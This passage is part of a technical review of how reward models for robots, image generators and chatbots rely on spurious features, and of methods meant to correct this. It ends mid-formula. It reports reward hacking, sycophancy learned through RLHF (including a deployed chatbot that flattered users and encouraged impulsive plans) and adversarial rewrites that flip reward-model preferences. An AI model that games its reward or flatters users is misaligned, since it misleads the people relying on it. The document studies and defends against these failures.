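| Source of reward | Placing a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 made errors that a person would easily notice. It gave a score of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, 2 to one that opened it, and 5 to one that ended with the monkey still in the gripper above the towel. It described the gripper in the first video closing around the handle and dragging the box, neither of which the video clearly shows. Its description of the second video ended before the drawer opened. These are perception errors, and a tendency to score any approach to the handle as a success would not explain both drawer errors,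 because the second score was too low.

A different experiment by Lee and colleagues gives evidence of a shortcut. Most of their training videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of successful demonstrations from many laboratories, and all of these had a score of 5. A model can fit those examples without checking whether the task succeeded, for instance by recognising the laboratory. To prevent this, the researchers kept each video and used language models to write new instructions that it fulfilled only partly or not at all. They also cut videos short, so that the same scene appeared with an unfinished task.

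Without either kind of added example, the error of Lee and colleagues' four-billion-parameter model rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Before any of this training, its error was 1.032, so training on the unaltered demonstrations had made it worse. Yet on videos from RoboArena, which include natural failures, the error was nearly the same with the added examples (0.806) as without them (0.797). Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider range of failures in the full training set. Reliance on the scene would produce the same pattern, and their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

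If the wording of the new instructions reveals the score, it could create a text-only shortcut, as the inserted details did in POVID. Lee and colleagues told the language model to match the style of the original instructions, which should reduce this risk. Testing the reward model without the video would measure how much it still relies on the wording. The results on the real arm can't come from this shortcut, because the instruction was the same in every attempt, so only the video could distinguish a good attempt from a bad one.

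Perception is harder when success and failure differ only slightly. A gripper one millimetre out of place can make an attempt fail. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed models two frames and asked which was closer to completing the task. Across eight simulated kitchen tasks, Gemini 3 chose correctly 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two methods designed to measure progress averaged 73% accuracy when the frames were more than seven seconds apart, but only 56% when they were one to five seconds apart. Because accuracy depended on the size of the visible change, these mistakes look like perception errors.

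Fine-tuning a smaller model on both successes and failures raised its accuracy to 93.6%. Training on successes alone gave 88.6%, but accuracy dropped by 26% on pairs that compared a success with a failure. In the success-only training pairs, the later frame was always the better one, so a model could predict the label from signs that time had passed. Sudhakar and colleagues paired successes with failures from the same starting scene and compared frames from the same moment, so neither elapsed time nor the background indicated which frame was better. The improvement may therefore come partly from better perception and partly from removing a shortcut.

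### What image generators learn to produce

For an image generator, the prompt corresponds to the robot's situation and the picture to its behaviour. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro on several rewards. HPS is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences. GDino uses an object detector to check that the requested objects are present. ORM uses a multimodal language model to judge whether the picture matches the prompt. Hong and colleagues also tested HPS and GDino together, and T2I-R1, an existing method that combines four rewards.

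Training on HPS first produced vivid backgrounds, then unnaturally saturated colours. GDino and ORM produced simpler pictures centred on the requested objects, often with duplicated or distorted shapes. Structural faults, such as extra limbs or a human body merging into a bear's head, appeared with every reward. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings, from 0 to 1, for the seven-billion-parameter generator.

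| Reward used in training | Match to prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| GDino | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

HPS alone made pictures more attractive but less realistic. Combining rewards removed the loss of realism on average, but saturated colours and distorted objects remained. With the one-billion-parameter generator, every reward improved all three average ratings. Reward hacking in these experiments therefore means that particular faults spread or persist, even when the pictures improve in other respects.

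Combining reward models can't correct a fault that none of them detects. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images made from the same prompts, one with visible structural faults and one without. HPS scored the image without faults higher in 53% of pairs. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. These ties are perception errors. If neither score changes when a chair gains an extra leg, a weighted sum of the two won't change either. Two other scorers, Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, favoured the faulty image in about 60% of pairs, so something that accompanied the faults probably raised their scores. The test doesn't identify that feature because the images in a pair differed in many ways. When Hong and colleagues added a reward for the absence of such faults to HPS and GDino, the larger generator's realism rating rose from 0.57 to 0.65.

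The saturated colours look more like the spinning arm in Reacher. People may well like vivid pictures within the range they compared, but the generator can make pictures far more vivid than any of those.

In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with rewards from HPSv3, a newer preference model. One prompt asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 training steps, the generator added a person nobody had requested, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. Kao and colleagues see this as part of a tendency to reward the presence of people, bright light and sharp detail over faithfulness to the prompt. But a single picture can't show that the person raised the score, which would require scoring the same picture with and without the person.

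Benchmark results for the same training were mixed. On short prompts, the generator's score fell from 61.0 to 58.8 on UniGenBench++, a test of how well pictures match their prompts, but rose from 65.3 to 68.8 on TIIF, another test of instruction following. HPSv3 matched human choices in 74.0% of held-out pairs from its own dataset and in 59.4% of pairs from a separate benchmark.

Some of the bias may come from the people who made the comparisons. Kao and colleagues also fitted a weighted list of written rules to 256 human comparisons. In one list, the rule with the most weight favours realistic and sophisticated lighting and colour. Another rule puts composition above literal accuracy, such as the right number of objects, when the picture looks much better overall. If people chose attractive pictures that departed from the prompt, a model that favours such pictures has learned their choices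 correctly, even though an engineer may want something else.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a preference model on about five million human votes covering more than 100 generators, then optimised the generator FLUX.2-dev against it. Even with that many votes, picture quality soon levelled off and then declined while the score kept rising. The same happened with PickScore, a publicly available preference model.

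Ban and colleagues randomly altered the brightness, contrast and saturation of pictures and added noise while training the preference model, so that its score would depend less on these properties. They also describe some reward models that encouraged garbled text nobody had requested, and generators that drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. Random colour changes don't remove either feature from a picture. Photorealism is also spurious for only some prompts. It improves a picture when someone asks for a photograph, so Ban and colleagues penalise it only where it conflicts with the request.

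## Which surface features do language reward models rely on?

A language reward model takes a prompt and a response as one sequence of text. In the usual design, which *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets out, a marker follows the response, and the network computes a hidden vector h for that marker. The vector is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that can depend on everything before it. A final linear layer W turns it into the score:

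$$r(x,y)=W\cdot h(x,y).$$

The vector can carry information about whether the answer is correct, but also about its length, format and tone, whether it agrees with the user, and which language model wrote it. As with an image, none of these is a separate input that engineers can remove.

Length, style and agreement with the user tend to occur with answer quality. A complete answer usually takes more words than an incomplete one. A capable language model writes better answers and has its own habits of phrasing and layout, so its style predicts quality. If the user is right, a correct answer also agrees with the user.

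Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how a correlation between two qualities in the training data affects a reward model's accuracy. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses for truthfulness and for following instructions, where the two ratings have a correlation of 0.63. They created artificial labels that gave three quarters of the weight to following instructions and the rest to truthfulness, and the reward models had to infer both qualities from the text. When the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on the ordinary test, which used new pairs like those in training, fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the correlation was negative, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

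### How the correlations get into preference data

Length is the most studied feature. Saito and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models acting as annotators favour verbose answers. Singhal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2024) that longer responses win more often in preference datasets and that reward scores rise with length. They also found that simple rewards for surface features could replace a reward model with little loss in the final chatbot's quality.

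Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, suggest that labelers favored longer responses because they took length as a sign of comprehensiveness. They looked for similar patterns in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair had list-style formatting, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon.

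We can't tell from these percentages whether people liked the lists or the content that came with them. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Rewriting can accidentally change other things, so the researchers had the language model rewrite each altered response back into a plain one, then compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

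Averaged across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. The four reward models tested disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure, so their preference for lists mostly matched people's. The reward models favoured responses that agreed with the user about as often as people did. General-purpose language models acting as judges, all from 2025 or earlier, chose the sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If such judges label new preference data, that data will reflect their biases too.

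The jargon result is striking because the training data favored jargon only slightly. One explanation is that the rewrites were extreme. For example, one replaces "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis", which is probably denser than most jargon in the training data. The reward models may therefore have extended a weak pattern far beyond the range where they learned it.

### What reward models memorise

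A reward model can fit a preference pair by learning a general rule or by memorising that pair. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) distinguishes these cases in two datasets in which users judged their own conversations.

PRISM has about 57,900 preference pairs from 1,400 users. In the first turn of each conversation, the user rated responses from up to four of 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100, and the winning model wrote all the later responses. The English part of Community Alignment that Verhoeven and colleagues used has about 137,000 pairs from 770 users in India and the United States. There, a single language model wrote four responses per turn, and the user only picked the best.

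For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five, and all of a user's pairs stayed together, so that a model couldn't learn a held-out user's taste from their other choices. They define the counterfactual memorisation of a pair as

$$\text{CM}=\mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+\succ y^-)\mid\text{pair in training}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+\succ y^-)\mid\text{pair held out}\big],$$

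where p is the probability that the model gives to the user's actual choice. If models trained on a pair give it 90% on average and the others give it 40%, CM is 0.5. A CM near zero can mean that the models get the pair right either way or wrong either way, so the two terms need separate attention.

To find out which pairs need memorising, they described each pair by how its responses differ in 84 features and added the datasets' own records. They then trained a small network on this information to predict both terms and CM, and used SHAP values, a standard attribution method, to divide each prediction among the features. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution.

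| Feature group | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | Community, in training | Community, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| User's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
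| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The models memorised easy pairs, where the user strongly preferred one response, more than hard ones. On PRISM pairs they had trained on, the models ranked the responses more confidently when the user's preference was stronger. On held-out pairs, the strength of preference made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a good model would get obvious cases right by a general rule and memorise the hard ones. Their training loss for PRISM included the strength of preference, which may have produced part of the effect. The pattern also appeared in Community, where the loss did not include preference strength, although the researchers had to estimate that strength from different users' choices on the same prompt.

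The reward models also memorised incidental patterns from how the datasets were collected. In PRISM, they learned to rank the 21 models that wrote the answers much as the users did (rank correlation 0.81 to 0.85). This helps on average, but accuracy dropped sharply on pairs outside the training data in which a usually weaker model wrote the better answer. In Community, the reward models did much worse on held-out users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this to the wave of recruitment, because nearly all of these users joined in the second wave and the study found no difference in their English or choice of topics. However, education and recruitment wave overlap too closely to really separate their effects. The reward models were given neither the users' education nor their recruitment wave, and could only have picked up traces of them in the prompts and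 choices.

The models learned general rules favouring length and compliance, and applied them too widely. Both features mattered more for held-out pairs than for training pairs. The models usually ranked an unseen pair correctly when the winner was longer or more complex, but had to memorise pairs with a shorter winner. A separate analysis of the network's internal features found that the most heavily memorised pairs in PRISM had brief winners, some only a word long. The models also had to memorise pairs where people preferred a refusal to a response that complied with the request.

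Sycophancy contributed little overall. One sycophantic feature, accepting the user's framing without question, was associated with high memorisation in both datasets, because the models did worse on held-out pairs where only the winning response had it. This suggests that the models did not reward this feature by default.

These were small and fairly weak reward models. They started from a language model with one billion parameters, and training adjusted the equivalent of about 2% of them. They ranked 63% of held-out pairs correctly in PRISM and 69% in Community. Accuracy was two or three points higher after one pass through the data, but Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes to study memorisation. A smaller run with a three-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results, though they draw no conclusion about models above ten billion parameters. Each held-out estimate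 comes from only five models. The SHAP values describe associations, so showing that a reward model uses length internally would require intervening on the model itself.

### Does the score depend on the prompt?

Long answers suit some prompts better than others, so a reward model that ignored the prompt could at best learn which length is right on average. Pairwise training only weakly encourages the model to use the prompt, because anything the prompt adds equally to both responses' scores cancels out. As Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, the prompt affects the predicted choice only if it changes how much some property of the response adds to its score.

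In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question from the input of reward models that grade solutions to maths problems. This changed the scores less than removing any other part they tested, and it made little difference to which solutions the models selected. Without selection, a language model solved 64.4% of problems on average across four benchmarks. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 solutions raised this to 66.5% when the reward model received the question and to 66.1% when it did not.

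Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed the scores much more than removing the question did, especially on grade-school problems, so the models do compare the solution with the question when they have one. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the problem and so carries much of the same information, which may be why removing the question changes the scores so little. But without the question, a coherent solution to a slightly different problem would look sound. These models learned from labels marking solutions as correct or incorrect, so the result may not apply to models of general preference.

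Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, provide evidence that general reward models do use the prompt. The correlation between each prompt's average score and the average human rating of its responses ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 across models. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15.

However, that result concerns how high a prompt's scores are overall, which pairwise training does not constrain. On another dataset, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variation in six models' scores. Such differences don't affect the optimal policy, but they matter to engineers who use scores to pick training data from many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one reward model to match people's average rating for each prompt and another without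 that target. The model without the target ranked slightly more pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the 30% of responses it scored highest had an average human rating 0.118 points lower than the other model's top 30%, on a scale from 0 to 4.

### Rewrites that reverse a preference

A reward model that judged only substance would rarely change which of two responses it preferred when both were reworded. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 changes of wording, spelling or layout to RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs. In the maths pairs, the correct solution happens to always put the final answer in a box, while the wrong one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When one of the changes swapped these formats, a leading reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so some of its apparent skill at maths had come from a preference for boxed answers.

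They also trained their own reward model in the ordinary way. The table shows how much its accuracy dropped after paraphrasing and, separately, after all the other changes.

| Type of test pair | Original accuracy | Drop after paraphrasing | Drop after other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 5.0 points | 15.9 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 6.6 points | 17.1 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 11.8 points | 9.1 points |
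| Reasoning | 86.6% | 4.9 points | 21.9 points |

Paraphrasing alone caused a moderate drop. The other changes include random typing errors, which users do make, and deliberate traps, such as marking each line of correct code with the comment "bad" and each line of wrong code with "good". The larger drops therefore overstate what would happen with ordinary text.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that newer models have the same weakness. Its method finds the words a score is most sensitive to, uses GPT-4o to replace them with near-synonyms, and repeats this until the preference flips. It also appends stock phrases. One model correctly preferred 2 August 1776 to 4 July as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. Its preference flipped after the method added a warning to the right answer that it might be misleading and a statement to the wrong answer that it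 was helpful and safe. Because the method searches for reversals and keeps the successes, it shows that reversals exist but not how common they are. The warning is also not quite neutral, since a reader who didn't know the date might reasonably heed it.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Optimisation can turn a slight preference in the scores into something the chatbot does nearly every time. Suppose a reward model scores structured answers 0.64 points above unstructured ones that are otherwise equally good, which corresponds to a 65.5% chance of winning under Bradley–Terry. By the optimal-policy formula, training multiplies the odds of a structured answer by exp(0.64/β), which is about 600 if β is 0.1. A chatbot that structured 10% of its answers before training would then structure more than 98% of them. Actual training usually stops short of the optimum, but it pushes in this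 direction even if the reward model's scores accurately reflect people's preferences.

Reward models can learn to rely on length and flattery in the same way. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) describe how this happens with flattery. The preferred responses in the training data mostly agree with the user, so the reward model learns to give agreement a high score, and the chatbot learns to agree. For length, Dubois and colleagues observed in 2023 that responses grew longer after reinforcement learning.

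*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a case in a deployed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. The company concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline evaluations and a trial with some users had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

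Spurious correlations in training data don't always lower a model's accuracy. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, added irrelevant patterns to training data, such as a date in every correct answer, and trained language models with DPO and two other methods. When they raised the share of affected examples from 10% to 90%, accuracy often fell, but in several maths settings it changed little or rose.

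### When length is a real merit

Length and list formatting can themselves make an answer better. Someone who asks for a detailed explanation wants detail, and many people find a list easier to use than a paragraph. Such features can therefore be both causal and spurious.

Suppose people value an extra 100 words at 0.1 points for their length alone. Suppose also that in the training data, an extra 100 words tend to come with useful information worth another 0.3 points, which the reward model can't detect directly. That information is an omitted variable, so the model will credit length with the full 0.4. A chatbot that pads its answers with 100 empty words then gains 0.4 points for something worth at most 0.1. Only the excess 0.3 in the weight on length is spurious, so calling length itself a spurious feature is shorthand.

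A good reward model may reasonably favor some lengths or formats, so Bharadwaj and colleagues compare how often a model prefers the exaggerated version with how often people do, rather than with 50%. By that standard, the four reward models' preference for structure was mostly justified, but their preference for vagueness was not. Methods that make the score completely independent of length would remove the justified 0.1 along with the rest. However, the test lengthens answers with redundant phrases, so it measures the value of padding and not the value of added content.

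How much of the weight is justified also depends on the task. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a reward that peaks at one level of conciseness for summaries and at another for creative writing. Between the two peaks, an extra sentence improves a story but makes a summary worse. A reward model therefore has to learn how the value of conciseness depends on the prompt. If stories dominate the training data, a model that doesn't learn this will favour longer summaries too.

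### The user's purpose as a missing input

People also differ in what they want from the same prompt, and the reward model usually has no input that records this. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the user's purpose can influence both the prompt and the judgement, which makes it a confounder, a hidden common cause. In their example, medical experts ask about specialised topics and prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that jargon suits such questions, although a patient who asked the same thing would want plain language.

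Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some annotators wrote ordinary requests and judged responses for helpfulness, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and judged responses for harmlessness. A later version adds artificial labels for the other goal to each part, which let them vary how often the goal matched the type of prompt, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data.

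The reward models received the goal as an explicit input, but when goal and prompt type always matched in training, accuracy fell to just under 55% on test pairs with the opposite combination, such as a provocative request judged for helpfulness. Giving each goal its own output layer, and training the shared layers to discard information about the goal, made the models more robust when goal and prompt type usually but not always matched. Neither change helped much when they always matched, because the training data then contained no examples of one goal applied to the other kind of prompt.

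Most preference datasets don't record the user's purpose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, or inferring their purpose from earlier conversations. Assigning prompts to annotators at random would remove the link between purpose and prompt, so experts and patients would judge answers to the same questions. But they would still disagree, and a model that isn't given their purpose as an input could only learn an average of their preferences.

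## Do invariance-based methods stop a reward model from using spurious features?

Padding an answer with empty words should not raise its score, and painting a box red should not make a robot prefer it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call this property counterfactual invariance. Let T(z) be the prompt and response as they would have been if the spurious feature had taken the value z. An invariant reward model satisfies

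$$r(T(z))=r(T(z'))\quad\text{for all } z, z'.$$

Preference data contain only one version of each response, so engineers can't check this equation directly. They can write the missing versions and add them to the training pairs, an approach the next section covers. The methods in this section instead impose a statistical condition on the scores or on the network's internal representation. Engineers can measure this condition in ordinary preference data, but meeting it does not guarantee invariance.

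### One scoring rule for several environments

Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, requires training data from several environments, such as different laboratories, camera set-ups or groups of annotators. The idea is that a causal feature predicts people's choices in the same way in every environment, while a spurious one does not.

Suppose the preference pairs come from two warehouses. The larger box wins 75% of comparisons in both, but the redder box wins 90% in the first and 80% in the second. If the two features are otherwise independent, the best Bradley–Terry weight on being larger is about 1.1 in both warehouses. The best weight on being redder is 2.2 in the first and 1.4 in the second. Ordinary training on the pooled data picks a compromise and relies more on redness than on size. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation Φ for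 which a single scoring rule w is the best possible rule in every environment e:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e L_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'}L_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

Here L_e is the loss on the pairs from environment e. If Φ passes on size and redness separately, no w meets the constraint, because redness would need two different weights. Dropping redness from Φ removes the conflict. The nested minimisation is hard to carry out, so in practice engineers add a penalty for each environment,

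$$\lambda\left(\frac{\partial L_e(w\,r)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2,$$

which is zero when multiplying all the scores by a constant slightly above or below 1 would not improve the fit there.

The method can't detect a spurious feature that behaves the same way in every environment. If the redder box won 90% of comparisons in both warehouses, the method would treat redness as causal. Several spurious features can also combine into one that looks stable. Suppose redness has a correlation of 0.8 with a box's true value in the first warehouse and 0.6 in the second, while shininess has 0.6 in the first and 0.8 in the second. Neither is stable, but their sum is related to value in the same way in both warehouses, provided that nothing else differs. A third warehouse where both correlations are 0.2 would show that the sum isn't stable either. In general, a combination of features must satisfy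 E − 1 linear equations to have the same covariance with value in E environments. With at least E standardised spurious features, some combination always does. A network that reads text or pixels may have access to hundreds of spurious features, while a preference dataset rarely has more than a handful of labelled environments.

Ye and colleagues give a practical reason why the method suits language reward models poorly. It requires data grouped by spurious attribute, and such annotations are hard to get for preference data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Ovinnikov and colleagues added an invariance penalty when learning rewards from diverse demonstrations. The language-model studies below use other methods.

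### Matching the scores across length bins

Wang and colleagues require the scores to have the same distribution at every value of the spurious feature. Engineers must name that feature and measure it. For length, each training step works as follows:

1. Sort the responses in the batch into M bins by length.
2. Score them with the current reward model.
3. Measure how far the distribution of scores in each bin differs from that in every other bin.
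4. Add the total difference, multiplied by λ, to the Bradley–Terry loss and update the model.

The measure in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It finds the function f, within a large family F of smooth functions, whose average differs most between two distributions P and Q:

$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in F}\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[f]\big)^2.$$

For a suitable family, this is zero only when P and Q are identical, so it also detects differences in spread that a comparison of averages would miss. The full loss is

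$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big]+\lambda\sum_{m,m'}\text{MMD}\big(P_m(r),P_{m'}(r)\big),$$

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, and P_m(r) the distribution of scores in bin m. In the length experiment, Wang and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs and up to 30 bins. At that maximum a bin holds eight or nine responses on average, so each estimate is noisy.

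They describe independence between score and feature as only a necessary condition for invariance, useful because it narrows the set of models that training can produce. Whether it is necessary depends on their causal diagram, which assumes that the part of a response that length does not affect is independent of length. If a capable language model writes answers that are both longer and better, this assumption fails, and enforcing independence can then destroy invariance.

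For example, suppose quality q and length z, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.4. The reward r = q is invariant to padding, because padding leaves quality unchanged, but it is not independent of length. If the relationship is Gaussian, the part of quality that is independent of length is q − 0.4z. A model that learned this score would penalize answers for being long and rank about 13% of pairs wrongly, while r = q ranks them all correctly.

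Wang and colleagues also tested a conditional variant, which applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses. Preferred responses can then be longer on average and still score higher.

The choice between a conditional and an unconditional penalty matters in Wang and colleagues' sycophancy experiment. In its 1,727 examples, the user suggested the correct answer to a question but expressed doubt. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred response with 80% probability and before the rejected one otherwise. A model that ignored the phrase and gave 1 to every preferred response and 0 to every rejected one would have an average score of 0.8 with the phrase and 0.2 without it. The unconditional penalty would therefore push the model away from these correct scores, while the conditional penalty would be zero.

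They then optimised chatbots against the reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm) and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. This measure may exaggerate the improvement, because if every response had a 97% chance of containing the phrase, all 50 would contain it for only 22% of prompts. The phrase was true whenever it appeared, so the experiment tests reliance on a stock phrase, not willingness to endorse users' mistakes.

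In another test, Wang and colleagues filtered product and film reviews so that all the positive ones mentioned a certain topic, such as food. They then trained models to classify the reviews, again with PPO as the last step. The bias measure is above zero if a model leans towards "positive" when the topic is present, and below zero if it leans towards "negative". The table averages the results for three topics in each dataset and ignores the sign of the bias.

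| Reviews | Penalty | Accuracy when the topic is present | Size of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | None | 70.1% | 13.9 |
| Yelp | Unconditional | 97.7% | 3.8 |
| Yelp | Conditional | 98.6% | 0.6 |
| IMDB | None | 73.9% | 18.2 |
| IMDB | Unconditional | 88.0% | 11.7 |
| IMDB | Conditional | 57.6% | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes | None | 67.0% | 9.9 |
| Amazon shoes | Unconditional | 65.3% | 2.3 |
| Amazon shoes | Conditional | 82.4% | 1.8 |

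Both penalties reduced the bias in every dataset, but neither was reliably better for accuracy. On IMDB, the model trained with the conditional penalty had accuracy not far above chance. Its low bias means little, because a model that guesses at random also has no bias. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off between bias and accuracy to future work.

They also used data with no added bias. With 60 bins for combinations of age, gender and race, the unconditional penalty halved an overall discrimination score from 0.121 to 0.058, and the chatbot's general quality changed little. The conditional penalty reduced the score to 0.084 but increased gender discrimination from 0.181 to 0.264 when only a name hinted at gender. For length, they trained 60 chatbots with different settings and compared them with 56 that used an ordinary reward model, most with an explicit length penalty. The MMD models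 gave a better balance of length and win rate. Larger values of λ also made the reward models rank shorter responses higher. This may correct length bias, but the q − 0.4z example shows that it could also overcorrect.

### Hiding the feature from a classifier

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that MMD can distort the reward by forcing the scores of different kinds of response together. They describe MMD as matching preferred responses to rejected ones, which Wang and colleagues do not do, but the concern is valid whenever the bins differ in real quality.

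Their alternative, DIR, penalises mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It also captures relationships that a linear correlation would miss. Engineers label each pair with a relative attribute b, such as whether the preferred response is the longer one. A small classifier q tries to predict b from Δh, the difference between the two responses' hidden vectors. Training alternates between improving the classifier and updating the reward model, whose loss includes λ times

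$$\frac1B\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid\Delta h_i)-\frac1B\sum_{j}\log q(b_j\mid\Delta h_i)\Big].$$

The penalty compares how well the classifier predicts the pair's own label with how well it predicts the labels of all B pairs in the batch. (The loss in the paper has the opposite sign, which would increase the information, but the text makes clear that the aim is to reduce it.) If half of the labels are "longer" and the classifier gives each correct label a probability of 90%, the penalty is 1.1. If the classifier can only guess, the penalty is zero.

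Relative attributes make the classifier's task easier, since it no longer has to predict an exact word count. Li and colleagues argue that they also avoid distorting the reward, but if λ is large, the penalty can still remove the part of the weight on length that people's preferences justify.

To test length bias, they used the Skywork preference data without adding any bias. Preferred examples in this dataset are shorter on average (623 tokens, including the prompt) than rejected ones (707). Even so, an ordinary reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.533 on RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers in different styles. Li and colleagues attribute this to the Bradley–Terry objective, though the model may have acquired the preference before this training. DIR reduced the correlation to 0.468, the lowest of the methods they tested. Length still accounts for 22% of the variance in scores,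 down from 28%, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that is justified.

The effect on artificial biases was clearer. Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to one response in 80% of training pairs, and 70% of those additions went to the preferred response. In the adversarial test, which put the phrase on the rejected response, an ordinary model was 79.7% accurate and DIR was 86.2% accurate. InfoRM, a method that compresses the whole representation without naming a bias, reached 84.0%. When only 20% of the training pairs contained the phrase, InfoRM did slightly better than DIR (86.6% against 85.1%).

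For format, they added pairs of identical text and falsely labelled the formatted version as better. Bold text made up 0.7% of the training pairs and lists 1.4%, yet an ordinary model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. DIR brought both figures to about 52%. On a filtered version of RewardBench, DIR was less accurate than the ordinary model in one category (93.0% against 98.3%) and more accurate in the other three.

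DIR can penalise several attributes at once, using a separate classifier for each, but doing so reduced the gain on each. When 40% of pairs contained the phrase, penalising sycophancy alone raised adversarial accuracy from 82.6% to 88.6%, while penalising both sycophancy and length raised it only to 84.4%.

### Changes that should leave the score alone

Ye and colleagues start from a set of transformations, such as making a response longer or more flattering, and require the reward to stay the same under each one. They treat the transformations as a mathematical group, which means they can be combined and reversed. A kernel, or similarity measure, averaged over the whole group would be unaffected by them, but computing that average is intractable, so in practice the method uses measured features. A program computes length and vocabulary variety, and GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and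 helpfulness from 0 to 10. Training never transforms a response to check whether its score changes.

The loss for a pair with reward margin Δr is

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta r-\lambda_1K)+\lambda_2\sum_j\operatorname{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2,\qquad K=\sum_j\alpha_j\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\Phi_j(y_w)-\Phi_j(y_l)\rVert^2}{\omega_j^2}\right),$$

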